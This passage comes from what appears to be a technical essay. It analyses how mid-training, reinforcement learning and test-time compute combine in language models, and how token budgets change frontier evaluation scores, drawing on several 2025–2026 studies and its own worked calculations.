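This is the best evidence of compounding in language models, because the starting model and the RL recipe stayed the same and only the training in between changed. The result also depends less on the choice of scale than the chess result does, because RL went from adding almost nothing to adding a lot. Zhang and colleagues' finding that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone fits with this result.

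It's less clear what the mid-training supplied. Llama's empty answer boxes look more like a failure to answer in a usable form than a lack of mathematical knowledge, and a model that rarely gives a proper answer rarely earns a reward. Some of the gain may come from teaching Llama to answer properly. The experiment also doesn't show why Qwen didn't need the mid-training, because Alibaba hasn't published enough detail about its pre-training data.

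*OctoThinker* found that extending mid-training to 100 billion tokens improved results after RL, but the improvement often didn't show in ordinary tests of the base model. A developer who chose a base model by its benchmark scores could therefore miss the one that RL would improve most.

### Putting reasoning data in earlier

Developers can also change the base model by mixing worked reasoning into the pre-training data. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pre-trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One got only general data, and the other three drew 20% of their tokens from different collections of questions with worked answers. They then applied supervised fine-tuning to the models, followed by RL for two of them.

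Even with its fine-tuning data doubled, the model trained without the early data scored 34.0 on average, below the 37.3 of the weakest model trained with it.

For RL, the paper's own scores don't support its further claim that the advantage widens at every later stage and produces "compounding returns". The table averages scores on the same four maths tests for the two models that went through RL.

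| Pre-training | After fine-tuning | After RL | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 42.8 | 46.1 | 3.3 |
| With reasoning data | 64.7 | 64.8 | 0.2 |
| Lead from reasoning data | 21.9 | 18.8 | |

The lead from early reasoning data remains after RL but gets slightly smaller. It seems to widen in the paper because the figure after fine-tuning, 9.3 points, averages several models and fine-tuning sets, whereas the figure after RL, nearly 19 points, compares only the two models in the table. The RL stage was short, a single pass over its data, and changed the scores very little. The results show that the gains from early reasoning data and RL can add together, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of longer RL.

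Adding a small, high-quality dataset to a large, varied one made no difference right after pre-training, when both models averaged 64.1, but after identical fine-tuning the model with the extra data was ahead by 4 points. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* gives a mathematical account of such cases, in which varied and balanced pre-training data builds abilities that don't show until post-training activates them. In the same framework, RL results keep improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard for the model.

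### RL before post-training

If a model needs some reasoning ability before RL pays off, developers could start RL sooner. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried this in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, using a method they call "thinking mid-training". A strong existing model inserts passages of reasoning into ordinary training text. The new model learns from these first by supervised training, then by RL, with a judge rewarding useful thoughts.

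The same researchers apply a similar idea to pre-training. The model writes the next 128 tokens of a document, and a judge compares its attempts with the original text and with a rewrite by a stronger model. Early on, the model learns mostly from the original and the rewrite, because its own attempts are poor. As those improve, the judge starts to reward them. When the team continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way, factuality improved by 36% and safety by 18.5% relative to standard pre-training. Some of that gain must come from the stronger model, which both rewrites the text and judges the attempts. The figures also measure the model before any later RL, so they don't show whether this training makes RL more effective.

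Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) further blur the boundary between pre-training and RL with a method they call Reinforcement Pre-Training. The model still predicts the next token, but it reasons first and gets a reward if the prediction is right, so any text can serve as RL data. Despite the method's name, they started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on the harder tokens in about 4,400 competition maths problems and their solutions.

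Reinforcement Pre-Training raised a model's accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%. After ordinary RL on maths problems, the original model's score rose from 51.2 to 52.7, while the version with Reinforcement Pre-Training rose from 56.3 to 58.3. Almost all of the benefit came from the higher starting score. RL added only half a point more to the second model than to the first, which is one question in a test of 200. The method also needs too much compute for anyone to use it on trillions of tokens, because the model writes eight chains of reasoning for each token it trains on.

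### How developers have divided their compute

The first open reasoning models used little RL. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero in early 2025 by applying RL directly to a base model. The RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. By the rule for reading a split, this balance would have been the best only if 1% more RL was worth about a twenty-seventh as much as 1% more pre-training. Reasoning models were gaining so much from RL at the time that 1% more RL was probably worth more than that, and the RL share was probably too low. That would help explain why companies expanded RL so quickly.

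Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, an older model with a much larger pre-training run. If so, OpenAI got a better model by using less compute for pre-training and more for post-training, which fits the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss series. Evidently, RL can substitute for some pre-training, since a weaker base model with plenty of RL can beat a stronger one with little. The comparison doesn't show how much the same RL would have added to GPT-4.5.

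For 2026, the public figures are the open Olmo 3 recipe, where the extra RL came to about 12% of pre-training, and SemiAnalysis's outside estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which put post-training and RL at several times the compute of pre-training by the end of the year. These estimates are far above the 28% from the chess models, but that figure is the best split for training one model once. A company can pre-train a base model once and then run RL on it for several releases, so RL can take up much more of its yearly compute than pre-training even if the split for each model is more even. Counting in GPU-hours also tends to raise RL's share, because generating answers usually gets fewer FLOPs per hour from a processor than pre-training does.

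## How test-time compute works and why reinforcement learning makes it pay

A trained model can use extra compute on a task in two ways. Serial scaling makes a single attempt longer, so the model can build on its earlier steps and correct them. Parallel scaling adds more attempts, each starting from the question. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these depth and width.

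One long attempt and several shorter ones can take different amounts of time even when they use the same total number of tokens. A model writes the tokens of one attempt in order, so an attempt with ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as long, while ten separate attempts can run at once. But parallel attempts can't use results from one another, and the system needs a way to choose among their answers.

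For agents, which are models that act through tools, serial scaling usually means more turns. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes a coding agent, sets its serial limit mainly in turns because codebases differ so much in size that token counts are hard to compare. In parallel scaling, the agent writes several fixes for a problem and a verifier picks one. Some products combine serial and parallel scaling. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

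Two papers from 2024 shaped the field. Snell and colleagues studied step-by-step search guided by a learned scorer, and also adapting the model's answers to each prompt. By choosing a strategy to suit each problem's difficulty, they got a small model to match or beat one 14 times its size, according to the online guide *Test-Time Compute Scaling*. *Exstill* (Wei, 2026), a paper about chip design, adds that this holds for problems the small model can already partly solve. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem 10,000-fold. They found that pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of k.

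### Choosing among attempts

A majority vote picks the most common answer and needs no outside information. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time. A vote among 64 attempts will then almost always be right. But if one tempting mistake accounts for 40% of attempts, the same vote is right only about 17% of the time. That is worse than a single attempt, and adding more attempts lowers the accuracy further. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, and two correct proofs or programs rarely do.

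A learned scorer is a model trained to estimate how good an answer is, so it can rank proofs and programs too. However, it may give a wrong answer the highest score, and a larger set of attempts contains more wrong answers that it overrates.

A real check tests the answer itself. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, although it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Software tests catch errors only in the cases they cover.

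Even a small error rate in checking answers can waste most of the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and a check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The user submits an accepted answer at random. The table gives the chance that it is correct.

| Wrong answers accepted | 10 attempts | 128 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 92% | 100% |
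| 0.1% | 18% | 89% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 66% | 67% |
| 5% | 15% | 29% | 29% |

With ten attempts, a check that accepts 1% of wrong answers does almost as well as a perfect one. With 10,000 attempts, it fails a third of the time, even though about 200 of the answers are correct. The success rate can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. In the last row, it is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%. The limit is lower for harder problems: if the model succeeds only 0.2% of the time, it is 17% with the check that accepts 1% of wrong answers.

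The accuracy of the check also affects whether RL and parallel attempts compound. With a perfect check and enough attempts, both a weak and a strong model get close to 100%, so RL adds little. With unlimited attempts and the check that accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that is right 2% of the time can reach 29%, a gain of 27 points, and one that RL has raised to 20% can reach 83%, a gain of 63 points. The odds of a right answer rise by the same factor of 20 for both models. RL and parallel attempts therefore compound when measured in percentage points but only stack when measured in odds, for the reasons given earlier about scales.

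### Deciding when to stop

Sampling a fixed number of attempts is wasteful, because if the first ten of 64 all agree, the other 54 will rarely change the vote. One older method samples attempts one at a time and stops when the leading answer is sufficiently unlikely to be overtaken. Zheng and colleagues tested it on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The model scored 23.2% on two mathematics contests, the same as with a vote among 64 attempts, and used about a third fewer tokens.

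Their own system, AutoTTS, has a coding agent write the stopping rules. The team first stored 128 attempts per problem from each of four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the answer each attempt would have given after every 500 tokens. A short program, the controller, then decides whether to start another attempt, extend one, look at its current answer, drop it, or stop and answer. Because the attempts already exist, the agent can test a new controller without running the language model again.

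The agent, Claude Code, wrote and revised controllers over five rounds, using logs that showed where earlier versions had wasted compute. The aim was to maximise

accuracy − γ × compute,

where γ sets how much accuracy a unit of compute has to buy. In early trials, the agent wrote controllers with up to ten adjustable thresholds and settled on extreme values that suited only the problems it was searching on. The team therefore required each controller to set all its thresholds from a single dial, with higher values allowing more tokens.

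At one setting, the best controller averaged 45.3% across the four models, compared with 45.2% for the 64-way vote, and used about 69.5% fewer tokens. A higher setting beat the best score of every hand-designed method in five of eight comparisons. The search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. Zheng and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024, and the controller also worked on two held-out contests. The benefit is mostly that it uses fewer tokens, and the evidence comes from small models on problems with short answers that are easy to compare.

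A follow-up, *From Pareto to Preference* (2026), keeps the stored attempts but also lets the controller choose between models. Users set their own limits, and after each trial the agent gets feedback on which limit its controller broke and by how much.

### How models learn effort settings

According to Wei, OpenAI's reasoning effort settings run from none to max and Claude's from low to max, while GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning one. Users pay for reasoning tokens as output tokens. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, with 76% fewer output tokens, so a better model can replace some test-time compute.

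Standard RL with verifiable rewards doesn't produce these settings, because it scores only the finished answer. According to Raschka, scoring the answer was enough for DeepSeek-R1 to start backtracking and correcting itself. But the reward didn't penalize length, so any extra text that raised the chance of success was worth writing. *When2Think* (2026) gives this as the reason models trained with RL use more tokens than models of the same size trained only on example solutions.

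A developer can teach effort settings by putting the setting in the prompt and making the reward depend on it:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × thousands of tokens.

Here λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, which is higher at lower effort. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 80% of the time with 10,000. At high effort, with λ = 0.01, the average reward is 0.58 for the short approach and 0.70 for the long one, so RL favours the long one. At low effort, with λ = 0.05, the averages are 0.50 for the short approach and 0.30 for the long one, so RL favours the short one.

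On a hard problem, the model might succeed 5% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 60% with 10,000. Even at low effort, the long approach has an average reward of 0.10 after the token penalty, compared with −0.05 for the short one. An effort setting trained this way therefore represents a penalty on each token rather than a fixed length, and the model should still write more on problems that need it. Developers can also train on examples of short and long reasoning labelled with the matching effort setting.

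### Longer problems and larger models

If models need more reasoning for harder problems, larger models might need less of it for the same problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, using five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The models had four tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets were properly nested, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones had an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The team made each task harder by lengthening its input from 2 items to 500, and gave each model 100 examples per length. A model could write up to 75,000 tokens.

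Success fell roughly exponentially with the number of items, n:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the success rate for the shortest possible problem, p_∞ is the rate that remains for extremely long ones, for example through guessing, and ν is the length scale over which the success rate declines. A larger ν means the model can handle longer problems. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

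A model with the same small chance of an unrecoverable error on every number would produce this curve. If p₀ is 1 and p_∞ is 0, a ν of 26.4 would mean the model handles each number correctly 96.3% of the time, and a ν of 363.5 would mean 99.7%. This explanation is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Doubling the number of parameters raised ν by a factor of about 1.6 for addition, so the length a model could handle grew more slowly than its parameter count. The same was true of the other three tasks.

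Larger models did not use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. In the list-lookup task, doubling the length of the list made correct outputs 1.43 to 1.48 times as long, and model size had no clear effect. This result is very uncertain because there were only five models. For a model ten times larger, the 95% interval for this task runs from about half as many tokens to 1.8 times as many. The largest model also used a different tokenizer, because it was built on Llama and the others on Qwen.

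*When2Think* seems to report the opposite, with larger models using fewer tokens and scoring higher, including in the same R1-trained family. The results probably differ because Laber and colleagues averaged the length of correct answers only. Small models fail more often, and a failing model can write for a long time. Both results would then be consistent, with larger models using fewer tokens on failed attempts but about as many on correct answers.

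Each token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 47 times as much compute as one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so equal token counts don't mean equal compute. The next table uses the fitted values for addition to compare one large model with many attempts by a small one. It assumes a perfect check, equally long attempts and the simplified curve above. Compute is the average needed for one correct answer, counted in attempts by the small model.

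| Numbers to add | Small model succeeds | Its compute | Large model succeeds | Its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 7 | 87% | 54 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 44 | 76% | 61 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 1,950 | 58% | 81 |

With 50 numbers, the small model uses about an eighth as much compute as the large one, but with 200 it uses about 24 times as much. This calculation is only a rough illustration, but it explains why Snell and colleagues' small model could replace a much larger one only on problems it partly solved.

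*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a comparison of published models by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a similar pattern. Larger models gained more per token than smaller ones on hard, long tasks, but less on easy ones. Whether better training and test-time compute compound therefore depends on the difficulty of the test. On average, cutting training compute tenfold required about 25 times as much test-time compute to compensate. The models differed in more than size, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

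### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning tokens don't always help. Laber and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which performance on mathematics and logic problems either fell as reasoning got longer or rose and then fell. Researchers call it underthinking when a model stops reasoning too early, and overthinking when it goes on too long.

Differences in problem difficulty can explain some of this pattern. Models write more on hard problems and also fail on them more often, so long reasoning would correlate with wrong answers even if every extra token helped. A fair test has to vary the length of the reasoning on the same problem.

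Longer reasoning can still lower accuracy, because a model that keeps checking its answer can replace a right one with a wrong one. Suppose that each round of checking fixes a wrong answer 10% of the time and spoils a right answer 5% of the time. Over many rounds, accuracy moves towards 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%, wherever it started. Checking therefore raises accuracy on a hard problem where the first answer is right 40% of the time, but lowers it on an easier one where the first answer is right 80% of the time.

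How much test-time compute helps depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Running a program gives it evidence that it can't get by rereading its own argument. The UK's AI Security Institute found that extra compute helps agents most when they can verify their own work, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Reasoning habits may not carry over to every subject. Wei cites work by Qian and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to reason on general tasks got worse at financial problems.

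### How much of the gain belongs to RL

In the checking example, RL could change both rates. If training raised the chance of fixing a wrong answer to 20% and cut the chance of spoiling a right one to 1%, accuracy would move towards 95% instead of 67%, so the same extra tokens would raise accuracy much more. This is the basic reason to expect RL and serial test-time compute to compound. RL rewards whole attempts, so it strengthens whatever ways of using a long attempt tend to succeed.

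In October 2025, Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement from reasoning models came from RL and how much came from longer reasoning. Like Epoch AI, he compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with thinking turned off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one. To correct for this, Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis, drew a line through them, and measured how far below it the older model lay. That distance is the gain from RL at equal length, and the remaining improvement, along the line, is the gain from longer reasoning.

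| Test | RL at equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hardest competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to about 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord concludes that most of the gain came from inference. He admits that the straight line exaggerates inference's share of the gain on the practice AIME, where the older model scored close to zero and a line that flattens near zero would fit better.

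The measurements are useful, but the percentages attribute the second column to inference alone, when its 28 points are what longer reasoning added to a model already trained with RL. Measuring the effect of longer reasoning without RL would require making the older model reason for 30 times as long, which nobody has tested. Depending on the result, the 34 points could be divided very differently between RL and inference.

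| If the older model gained this much from 30 times the length | Length alone | RL alone | Only from having both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 6 | 28 |
| 10 points | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| 28 points | 28 | 6 | 0 |

In the first row, the gains attributed to RL and to length depend on which is counted first. If RL comes first, it adds 6 points and length adds 28. If length comes first, it adds nothing and RL adds 34. Both splits are correct, but the numbers don't measure what one layer does by itself.

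Ord himself says that RL "unlocked the ability to productively use much longer chains of thought", so the first row is closer to the truth than the last. His practical point still holds despite this objection, because developers pay for RL once, while users who want the extra 28 points must pay for the long reasoning every time, whichever layer the gain is attributed to.

The two models may also differ in more than reasoning training. Ord notes that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model, some of the 6 points would come from that, so RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length. It would also be unclear whether RL or the better base model made the long reasoning useful.

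### A steeper curve or a longer one

RL could raise the value of test-time compute by making each extra token more useful or by letting the gains continue for longer. Ord's comparisons between successive OpenAI models give some evidence about the first. Besides the threefold reduction in tokens from o1 to o3 described earlier, he finds that GPT-5 matched o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond with about a third as many tokens.

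If the newer model always needs a third as many tokens to reach the same score, its curve on a logarithmic axis is shifted sideways but is no steeper. If scores also rise by 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, the newer model stays about 14 points ahead wherever both curves are straight. Both models gain equally from ten times as many tokens in that range, so the layers' gains in percentage points add rather than multiply.

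They would compound at higher token counts, where the older model stops improving and the newer one doesn't. MIRI found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, and that this number grew over time, while the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Later models also had better pre-training and tools, so MIRI's data can't show that RL alone raised the number. But together with Ord's comparisons, the data suggest that newer models differ from older ones more in how long extra reasoning keeps helping than in how much each token adds.

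### Whether the cost of long reasoning persists

Ord argues that if most gains need long reasoning, progress will depend on costs that recur with every use and can't be spread across more customers. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost may not last. It agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, but points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

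FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on it at high effort. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for several kinds of benchmark.

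Epoch AI gives several causes for the fall in cost. Developers can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one, which makes each token cheaper to produce. They can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. New processors cut the cost further. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, so costs may be falling more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

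The reply is convincing for abilities that models already have, but less so for the newest ones. If the price per token falls tenfold in a year but the hardest tasks that models can newly do need ten times as many tokens, the newest abilities cost as much to use as last year's did when they were new. Epoch AI is therefore right about companies that can wait for prices to fall, but Ord is right about those that always want the best available result.

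Part of that rising cost may also be reasonable, because longer tasks take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task to get a better result. People charge about twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. The article predicts that AI costs will rise in the same proportion at first, then much faster as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. With more capable models, costs would stay proportional to task length for longer tasks. The article's graph illustrates this prediction with invented data, not measurements.

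### Reasoning past the length used in training

The length of a model's attempts in RL may affect how far extra reasoning keeps helping. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per attempt in RL. More tokens might help only up to about that length, or performance might keep rising at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". The term applies to methods a model learns in training, such as long reasoning or dividing work among several agents, and not to a majority vote added from outside.

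A single unusually long training attempt shouldn't decide which case a model falls into. Tillman therefore measures from N, the lowest level of compute per task for which tasks above that level use at most 1% of all training compute. Suppose a run includes a million tasks at 10^17 FLOPs each and one task at 10^21. The large task uses just under 1% of the total, so N stays at 10^17. Ten such tasks would use 9% and raise N to 10^21, even though they make up only one in 100,000 of the tasks. Tillman says the exact percentage isn't important, as long as nearly all the learning happens below N.

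He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N and then levels off, its ceiling is 20. The *slope* compares the gains past N with what the earlier curve predicts. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at compute x is the number p that satisfies

performance at x = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

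Suppose a model scores 50% at N, after gaining 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The curve predicts 70% at ten times N. If the model scores 60% there, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. If it scores 65% at a hundred times N, where the curve predicts 90%, it has gained 15 of the predicted 40 points, so p has fallen to 0.375.

The slope depends heavily on the choice of f. If performance below N was the lower part of an S-curve about to flatten, the right prediction at ten times N might have been 60%, and p would be 1. A test that is too easy can also make performance seem to level off too early. Comparing models fairly would require using the same kind of curve for each and a test hard enough for all of them.

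Tillman says there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate in this way. He thinks companies began to master it only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to work best in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. He also expects it to improve as companies find better ways to manage long contexts and groups of agents. The growing useful token budgets in MIRI's data fit this account, but they would also grow if companies simply trained on longer attempts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the distribution of compute per task in training, which Tillman notes is usually unknown outside the companies.

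Whether a model can extrapolate affects how much RL compute a developer needs. Without extrapolation, teaching a model to make good use of ten times as many tokens means training it on attempts about ten times as long, each of which takes about ten times as much compute to generate. If a model could extrapolate to at most 20 times its training length, one trained on 100,000-token attempts could keep improving up to about 2 million tokens with no further training. The same RL run would then be more useful to anyone willing to use more compute on each task.

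## How the effort put into an evaluation changes the score

Evaluators have to decide how long a model can work on a task before they stop it. If they stop it too early, it may fail only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tested how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave leading models far larger token budgets than most published evaluations do.

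### One setup, seven benchmarks

The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks bring the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five separate runs at each task, and in the main experiment it did so both with and without being told whether its answers were right. All runs in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with three allowances.

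- Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The cybersecurity runs could use 50 or 100 million.
- When the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part, so it could continue beyond the length it can handle at once.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. A judge model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

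These budgets are smaller than they sound, because they count input as well as output, and an agent rereads its history at every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the agent produces 100,000 new tokens but processes about 5 million.

The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual published budget with scores at the cap. The last column gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

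| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
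| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, mainly because the token budget grew by a factor of only 1.4. The slope is close to FrontierMath's, although the estimate is rough because it covers such a short range. All six models were still improving when they reached the TerminalBench cap. HealthBench scores barely changed with 625 times the usual budget, so a lack of tokens wasn't limiting them under this setup.

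The FrontierMath result is the least certain. It comes from 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the error range is almost as large as the gain. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

Cybersecurity scores kept rising the longest. All ten models tested on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

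### Why AISI's blog gives larger figures

AISI's blog post about this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that larger budgets raised performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. These figures look inconsistent with the table, especially the one for software.

The software figure starts from a much smaller token budget. Published evaluations stop TerminalBench runs at between about 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro runs at between about 0.5 and 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of each range, while the blog measured them from 1 million tokens. Most of the improvement on these benchmarks happens between 1 million tokens and the top of the range.

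The 22% is probably a relative increase, because starting from fewer tokens can't explain it. The paper also starts FrontierMath at 1 million tokens and reports a gain of 11.7 points. It starts Humanity's Last Exam at only 64,000, so starting at 1 million could only make that gain smaller. On FrontierMath, the 11.7-point gain took the average score from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The software figure may be relative too, in which case it would be worth about 13 points.

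### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately.

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
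- *Reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

They then estimated how each changed from the oldest model to the newest, at average task difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solution | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
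| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on only four. On capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks. The efficiency estimates compare somewhat different sets of tasks, because newer models solve harder ones that may need more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the saving was about 60% instead of 75%.

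Reach and reliability overlap, so a large improvement in reliability can look like new reach. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, while one that solves it half the time has an 81% chance. The averages also hide tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. According to AISI, these make up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

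### Whether better models gain more from effort

If better models gain more from the same increase in token budget, model quality and test-time compute compound. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by measuring how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from where its score first passed 5% to where its curve flattened.

On capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always had steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between slope and release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that each newer model had a steeper curve than the last, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and weak or close to zero on the other three benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation of at least 0.60 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven, so most of the evidence for a trend comes from the capture-the-flag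 tasks.

These slopes are in percentage points, so some of the difference between them may come from the scale itself, as explained earlier. AISI's time horizons help here because they have no upper limit. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the best current models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Across models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Since that trend is measured in doublings, the extra tokens multiplied the horizons of newer models by more than those of older ones. The compounding in cybersecurity therefore shows up both in percentage points and in ratios of human time.

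The same ratio of human time can represent different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both of the AISI examples start above 30 minutes, so this probably doesn't explain them, but the cybersecurity tasks may have their own ranges where difficulty barely rises with human time.

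The comparison also can't separate the effects of better pre-training and more RL. MIRI's comparison of published models found no consistent trend in the gain per token, and AISI found the same on half of its benchmarks. Where the two disagree, AISI's evidence is stronger than MIRI's because every model in AISI's main experiment used the same scaffold.

By contrast, newer models tend to gain less from splitting the same number of tokens across parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten runs did better on average on every benchmark. The average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to gain less on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with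 one long run. This is partly because newer models have less room to improve, but a single long run also gives them more chance to find and correct their mistakes.

### What a correctness signal is worth

In one condition, the model got the same message after every answer, saying that the answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there the model saw its score.)

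The signal made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. Further submissions added 9.3 points without the signal and 25.2 points with it, for totals of about 33% and 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 12.7 points without the signal and 16.0 with it. The signal had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

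When models weren't told that their answers were wrong, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Telling the model that an answer was wrong made it try something else, and most of the gain in score took 12 or 13 submissions to appear. Models may have needed this feedback less on TerminalBench and FrontierMath because they could run code and check some of their work.

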